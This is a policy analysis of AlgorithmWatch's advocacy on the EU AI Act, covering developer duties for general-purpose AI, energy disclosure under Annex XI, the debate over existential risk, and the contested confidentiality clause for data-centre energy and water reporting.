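AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act and General Purpose AI*, published in September 2023 with the University of Amsterdam's AI, Media & Democracy Lab, called for that clause to be deleted. The brief came out of a July workshop of academics and campaigners. Its central idea was that providers and deployers should share responsibility. Providers would assess and reduce the harm from developing and training a model, and deployers would do the same for the harm from their particular use. Each would have to give the other the information needed to comply. Regulators would check whether the contracts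 between them were fair, since a large provider can usually dictate its terms.

The brief went further on the environment than the April paper and dropped its "upon request" condition. It asked that providers and deployers of GPAI both carry out an environmental impact assessment, publish the results and make their best efforts to minimise the impact in every phase of the life cycle.

In the brief, AlgorithmWatch also called for rights for the people affected by AI systems. A rejected applicant could demand an explanation, speak to a human, object to the use of the system and seek a remedy in court. These rights would apply against any company in the chain, and organisations could bring complaints on behalf of groups. Where harm was plausible, the company would have to prove that it had done everything it reasonably could to prevent it. This might be the most valuable of the proposals for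 an applicant who cannot see inside the model.

In the brief, AlgorithmWatch and its partners also opposed leaving the method for these assessments to technical standards. Industry dominates the bodies that write such standards, and the groups thought a product-safety approach was poorly suited to fundamental rights. They wanted the Commission to set the method in further legislation, with help from civil society and affected groups. They accepted common specifications for some technical questions, and energy measurement is an obvious candidate for these.

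The spring statement, the September brief and the November op-ed don't name Mollen. Her closest signed comment on GPAI from that year is in *Just Measure It*, where she and Vieth-Ditlmann complained that providers of large language models tend to disclose only the energy and emissions of a single training cycle. Their complaint supports disclosure by the original developer. It doesn't show whether she shared the views in the statement, brief and op-ed on disclaimers or the burden of proof, although her later criticism of market concentration suggests she might have.

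### The dispute over self-regulation

On 10 November 2023 the trilogue deadlocked over foundation models, as Bareis (2023) describes. Spain, which then chaired the Council, had proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" models only. Germany, France and Italy rejected even that. In a joint paper they called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023).

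The three governments argued that the risks come from applications of AI, so the law should regulate those and not the technology itself. They have a point, since the same language model can write a birthday greeting or rank job applicants, and only the second use can keep someone from getting a job. The governments also opposed "un-tested norms" for models, as quoted in TechInformed's *France, Germany, and Italy reach agreement on AI regulation*. Their code would have had developers publish technical data sheets, the results of bias studies and the intended uses of a model, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. A European body would have drawn up guidelines. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reported that the code would have applied to small providers as well as large ones,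 but without sanctions at first. The governments feared that customers would trust small European firms less if only the big companies had to comply.

Naudts, Spielkamp and colleagues (2023) replied in *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger*, an op-ed for AlgorithmWatch. Its four authors included Vieth-Ditlmann and Matthias Spielkamp, the organisation's executive director. Most of their detailed criticism concerned the Spanish compromise. They found criteria such as performance "well above the average" too vague to apply. They also objected that the amount of data or computing behind a model is a poor measure of its effect on society, because careful training can make a large model safer and a malicious user can do a lot of damage with an average one. Another objection was that providers could still avoid responsibility through their terms of use if they made reasonable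 efforts to detect abuse. The Spanish text also postponed the monitoring of systemic risks until models became more powerful, although Naudts and colleagues already saw harm to privacy, data workers and the environment.

They accused the three governments of risking the whole law to protect two AI companies, Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral, and called this "reckless". They considered the choice between rights and innovation a false dilemma, but did little to demonstrate this and didn't estimate what the rules would cost a company of Mistral's size.

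However, the governments' argument was weak on the environment. Training consumes electricity and water before anyone has decided what the model is for, so a law that covers only applications applies too late. A voluntary code without sanctions might have produced some figures, but the companies with the worst figures would have had little reason to publish theirs.

### The pause letter and the distraction argument

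AlgorithmWatch also refused to support a much more drastic proposal, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The letter called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. Angela Müller, AlgorithmWatch's head of policy and advocacy, argued that a pause would not address the effects of models that companies had already released, and would strengthen those companies' monopoly on defining "ethical" AI.

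That is a reasonable objection to the pause as a remedy. But the letter also called for new regulators, audits and liability for harm caused by AI, demands that overlap considerably with AlgorithmWatch's own programme.

AlgorithmWatch called the warnings that AI might end humanity a "red herring" without any foundation, and said a political strategy lay behind them. Spielkamp said the scenarios were designed to distract from dangers that need immediate attention. AlgorithmWatch traced them to longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to the far future. Mollen made a similar distinction between hypothetical and existing harms in her 2025 article, but she did not sign this statement.

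AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, Kayser-Bril (2026), makes the fullest version of the distraction argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, but he argues that AI executives instead point to a future catastrophe, which makes present harms look small and the executives look indispensable. He notes that none of the executives who called for the pause then observed one. In September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and moments later praised the American companies' voluntary rules. Within months she was pushing to weaken the AI Act.

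This sequence shows that the warnings may have helped the industry, but not that the industry made them for that purpose, and Kayser-Bril himself thinks a secret agreement unlikely. In its own op-ed, AlgorithmWatch also gives a more ordinary explanation for the threat to the GPAI rules, which is that three governments wanted to protect their national companies. The postponed monitoring in the Spanish proposal is better evidence for the distraction argument, because there a focus on future models displaced a duty that applied to current ones.

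The concern did not begin with the executives either. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade on non-profits and grants concerned with existential risk from AI, and groups such as ControlAI now campaign on it from outside the companies. The donors also funded training for people who went to work in AI labs, so the movement and the industry are connected. But a law professor writing in Undark, who criticised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, still believed that most of its signatories were "genuinely concerned".

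The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that the cognitive work AI models can do is growing more than twentyfold a year, and that life will continue as usual only if several trends in AI development nearly stop. They say preparation has to start early because some problems will arise before advanced AI can help solve them. If they are right, waiting for documented harm would mean acting too late. Their argument gives no reason to neglect discrimination or emissions. Duties on the original developer would help address both present harms and the risks of advanced AI, because biased data and dangerous abilities enter a model before it reaches the firms downstream.

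By September 2025 AlgorithmWatch had moved some way towards this view. In the organisation's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that they take long-term risks seriously, including those from increasingly powerful models. They no longer dismiss such risks as baseless, but they reject making artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, the sole focus of policy.

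Loi and colleagues mainly criticise the arithmetic of longtermism. If a trillion people might live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today. By this reasoning, reducing that risk outweighs correcting any present injustice, however uncertain the one per cent may be. Loi and colleagues object that such probabilities come from experts' personal judgements about unprecedented events, and that violations of basic rights don't belong in a sum where larger benefits can cancel them. They also suspect that the method overlooks indirect routes to disaster. For example, rights violations could erode democracy and leave a society unable to cooperate against any serious threat.

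These are good reasons to distrust the large numbers, but the case for caution doesn't depend on those numbers. A one per cent chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. Loi and colleagues also accuse their opponents of treating superintelligence as inevitable, but the passage they quote from MacAskill and Moorhouse relies on trends that could, in principle, stop.

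The position paper remains AlgorithmWatch's most carefully thought-out statement on the subject. Kayser-Bril's newsletter article, published under his own name seven months later, is closer in tone to the organization's statements from spring 2023.

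## What must AI and data-centre companies disclose in the EU today?

Developers of general-purpose AI models must record how much energy their models consume, and operators of large data centres must report their energy and water use to an EU database. The public cannot see the models' records or the reports from individual data centres. The first EU labels for individual data centres are due in August 2027, and they will show efficiency rather than total consumption.

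### What the final AI Act requires

AlgorithmWatch got one of its two main demands. Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models now have legal duties of their own, regardless of what their customers do with the models. Lawmakers reduced the other demand, environmental disclosure for every AI system, to one item in an annex.

| Proposal in 2023 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|
| Duties for the original developers of GPAI models | Adopted (Article 53) |
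| Documentation of resource use for any AI system | Energy consumption only, and only for GPAI models (Annex XI) |
| Public access to the figures | None; authorities can request them |
| Logging of resource use by high-risk systems | Technical standards on resource use (Article 40) |
| Environmental assessment by deployers of high-risk systems | Voluntary codes of conduct (Article 95) |
| Environmental harm as a ground for high-risk status | Not adopted |

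Under Article 53, a GPAI provider must write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI requires the documentation to include the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A provider that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used. The authorities must keep trade secrets confidential. Mollen and Vieth-Ditlmann had asked for public reports instead. Firms that build products on the model receive a different set of documents, which need not mention energy, so the maker of a hiring tool still has no right to learn how much electricity was used to build the model behind it.

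The Act exempts providers from writing this documentation for models released under a free and open-source licence if the models' parameters, architecture and usage information are public. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Annex XI doesn't mention water, the manufacture of hardware or the place of training, on which the emissions depend.

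It is debatable whether the duty covers inference. One item in the annex concerns the computing used to train the model, but the next concerns the energy consumption of "the model", with no mention of training. *AI, Climate, and Regulation*, by Ebert, Alder and colleagues, proposes interpreting the duty to include inference. The wording supports this reading, as does the requirement to keep the documentation up to date, because the energy consumption of a finished training run never changes. In practice, though, a provider can't measure how much energy its model uses on a customer's own servers.

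Article 40 requires the Commission to request technical standards for documenting and reducing the energy and other resources that high-risk systems use over their life cycle, and for developing GPAI models energy-efficiently. Companies don't have to follow such standards, and AlgorithmWatch complained in 2023 that industry dominates the bodies that write them. Article 95 only encourages codes of conduct on environmental sustainability, much as the Commission proposed in 2021. By August 2028, the Commission must review progress on the GPAI standards and assess whether binding measures are needed.

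### The exemption for missing data

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that sets out how GPAI providers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. On the code's documentation form, providers report the energy used in training but, for inference, only a benchmarked amount of computation. If a provider can't estimate its training energy because a cloud or hardware company hasn't supplied critical information, the provider may state what is missing instead.

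Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, objected that same month. He argued that the exemption violated the Act and urged the Commission to fix it when it assessed the code (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. In October, Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, arguing that the exemption made the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

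Lagodinsky has the stronger legal argument. Under the Act, a provider that doesn't know its model's energy use can estimate it from computing resources, which it has to document anyway. With the chip type and the number of GPU-hours, it can make a rough estimate using the manufacturer's power rating and a typical PUE. The result might be far off, but Annex XI allows estimates. The code's exemption would be easier to defend if it applied only to precise measurements.

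The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. She asked the Commission to address the complaint about energy reporting and to clarify why it could not assess individual parts of the code, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. She also asked how the Commission would decide whether to approve the code through an implementing act, which would give it general validity across the EU. Lagodinsky had suggested this step, though approving the code unchanged would also entrench the exemption. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* listed the inquiry as ongoing in spring 2026, and it is unclear whether Anjinho has since closed it.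 Her recommendations would not bind the Commission.

### Enforcement and a common method

The GPAI duties have applied since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Because the documentation goes only to authorities, and only when they ask, outsiders can't check whether a provider has recorded an energy figure.

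The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The postponement doesn't apply to the energy documentation for GPAI models, but it delays when standards on the resource use of high-risk systems would matter in practice.

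The Act also lets the Commission prescribe how providers measure energy, so that their figures become comparable and verifiable. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a study the Commission has ordered on this and the consultation it held for the study. The consultation asked developers, deployers and suppliers which data they can obtain and which indicators would suit AI. The AI Office has promised an aggregated summary of the answers. The planned framework would cover inference as well as training, and could lead to a label for AI energy use and emissions. Such a label could give the public information that the documentation duty doesn't, if all companies use the same definitions.

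### What data centres report

Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the total to reach 1,000 TWh by 2030 under governments' stated policies, and AI facilities to account for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). The effects are uneven, and data centres in the Dublin area already take half of the electricity supply, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*.

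The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, as revised in 2023, requires operators to report on data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment. The first reports were due in September 2024 and the second in May 2025, and later ones are due every year, according to Mondaq's *Adoption of EU wide scheme rating the sustainability of data centres*. Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026) lists many of the indicators: total energy consumption, the amount and type of renewable energy, the temperature and reuse of waste heat, the refrigerants in the cooling system, total water input, and drinking water input. These figures cover a whole data centre, so they don't separate AI from the email, video and banking services that may run there too.

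The Commission publishes only totals and averages. *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that European data centres used 20.7 TWh of electricity and more than 8 million cubic metres of water in 2025. The true figures must be higher, because many operators haven't reported. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) found that only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported by April 2026, and that the Commission considered 80% of the data accurate and reliable. If the errors are spread evenly, reliable data exist for less than a third of eligible sites.

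### The copied clause

Under the directive, operators are expected to publish their figures unless these are trade or business secrets. But Article 5 of the detailed rules that the Commission adopted in March 2024 requires the Commission and the member states to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres".

AlgorithmWatch and Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels organisation that tracks lobbying, traced the origin of this clause. Investigate Europe, a team of journalists, published the results in April 2026 with media partners in nine countries. The Commission's first draft, from December 2023, said only that the data would appear "in aggregated form". Early in 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed the same new article. The Commission adopted it almost word for word,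 along with a recital.

A Commission official first told Schmidt and Joyner, on condition of anonymity, that confidentiality had always been part of the proposal. Days later a spokeswoman acknowledged that the Commission had changed the wording "by using parts of the proposals submitted by stakeholders", according to The Star's *EU denies bowing to tech lobby on data centre green impact* (2026). She said the intention was still to protect business secrets. Microsoft said it supported greater transparency and was taking steps towards it "while protecting confidential business information". DigitalEurope did not respond.

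As the Commission says, its first draft didn't provide for publishing site-level figures, but a resident or journalist could have requested them under freedom-of-information law, and an official would have had to consider the request. The new clause was meant to prevent disclosure through such requests. DigitalEurope warned in its submission of "reactive data publication in response to access requests from competitors and NGOs", and Microsoft raised the same concern. In early 2025 a Commission official reminded national authorities of the clause and wrote that all requests had "been so far refused", according to the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*.

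Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, citing in particular the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that guarantees public access to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam said officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. That objection would apply even if the Commission had written the whole clause itself.

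In *Copy, paste, govern*, AlgorithmWatch and Corporate Europe Observatory demanded that the Commission delete the clause. This is AlgorithmWatch's most specific recent demand on climate. It is the organisation's own, since the article names neither Mollen nor any other staff member as its author. Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* reports that 35 MEPs asked for the same deletion in a May 2026 letter to the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall.

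### Labels without totals

The Commission kept the clause. On 21 September 2026 it presented a rating scheme that will give each data centre above the 500-kilowatt threshold a public label. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) explains the July draft, in which the label has separate grades from A to G for PUE and water usage effectiveness (WUE), the water a site takes in per kilowatt-hour its computing equipment uses. For PUE, an A requires at most 1.15, and anything above 1.90 gets a G. For WUE, an A requires at most 0.10 litres, and anything above 1.00 litre gets a G. The label also covers the energy source, readiness to reuse waste heat and flexibility towards the power grid.

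Both grades are ratios, so they don't show how much a site consumes. Suppose the computing equipment in a large data centre uses 100 million kWh a year, and the site just earns an A in both categories. The site consumes 115 million kWh of electricity and 10 million litres of water. A small site whose equipment uses 5 million kWh, with a PUE of 1.95 and a WUE of 1.10, gets a G in both, but consumes only 9.75 million kWh and 5.5 million litres. The A-rated site would put more strain on a town's weak grid, or on its water supply in a dry summer.

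Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, made this objection in a complaint to the committee that oversees the Aarhus Convention. Its reporters had requested the full set of indicators in all 27 member states. Lighthouse Reports argues in *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) that the Commission holds the actual figures but publishes ratios that "conceal more than they reveal". The committee was due to rule in November on whether it could hear the case.

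Parliament and the Council had two months to object to the scheme. WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026), a campaign page, urged MEPs to object by 9 November because of the confidentiality clause. But neither institution can amend this kind of regulation, so an objection would have stopped the labels and left the 2024 clause in force.

Operators do not yet have to meet a minimum efficiency standard. *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on one until 14 December 2026 and plans a legislative proposal for the second quarter of 2027. Meanwhile, the Commission wants to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Under a leaked draft described in Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026), it would pursue this through a voluntary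 agreement.

The German government's draft revision of the energy efficiency law would considerably relax the requirements for data centres and bring the law back to the EU minimum, according to Oder (2026), in *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* ("Hearing on the Energy Efficiency Act"). EU law keeps site-level data secret under a clause that companies helped to write. AlgorithmWatch reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the German industry association Bitkom have cited harmonisation with EU law as a reason to make this data secret in Germany too.

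### Should the figures be public?

People who live near a planned data centre need to know its total consumption to judge how it would affect their water supply and electricity grid. They may soon have less time to find out, because a draft EU law would cap public consultation on major construction projects at 90 days. Researchers need the figures too. Alex de Vries-Gao of VU Amsterdam, who estimates AI's environmental footprint, told Schmidt and Joyner that "public information is extremely limited" and that he has had to rely mostly on aggregated data. Dozens of investors have also asked for water and energy data by site, according to AlgorithmWatch.

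Companies answer that the data are commercially sensitive. This is partly true for models, because a competitor who knows the training energy and chip type can estimate how much computing the developer needed. For data centres, details such as how fully the servers are used might reveal a firm's costs or spare capacity, but a site's annual water consumption reveals much less. This is a reason to assess each indicator separately, as Irion suggests, and to publish the totals even if some details stay secret.

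Security could justify withholding details of cooling and backup systems, but it hardly justifies withholding a yearly total for a building in plain view. The labelling rules already exempt data centres that support defence and civil protection. Cost is also a weak objection to publication, because operators and GPAI providers must collect most of the figures anyway. It is a stronger objection to new duties to measure water or hardware.

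According to Schmidt and Joyner, the Commission worries internally that operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. The low response rate makes this plausible, but it also shows that many operators don't report even when their figures are kept confidential. Member states are responsible for making operators comply, and penalties would address the problem more directly than promising confidentiality.

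Weak comparability is the most serious problem. When the Commission adopted the rating scheme, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected in *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026). Cooling a building is harder in Seville than in Stockholm, and operators can often save electricity by evaporating more water. A ranking by PUE alone would reward them for doing so even in a drought. But the difficulty mainly affects rankings, since the local water company can use a site's total in litres without comparing it with other sites.

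Site-level figures also give a data centre's total without showing which models caused it, while model-level figures leave out which town supplied the water. Mollen finds that consumers lack alternatives, and until that changes, model-level figures can do little for them. Site-level figures could affect decisions now, because a local authority considering a planning application can refuse permission or attach conditions.
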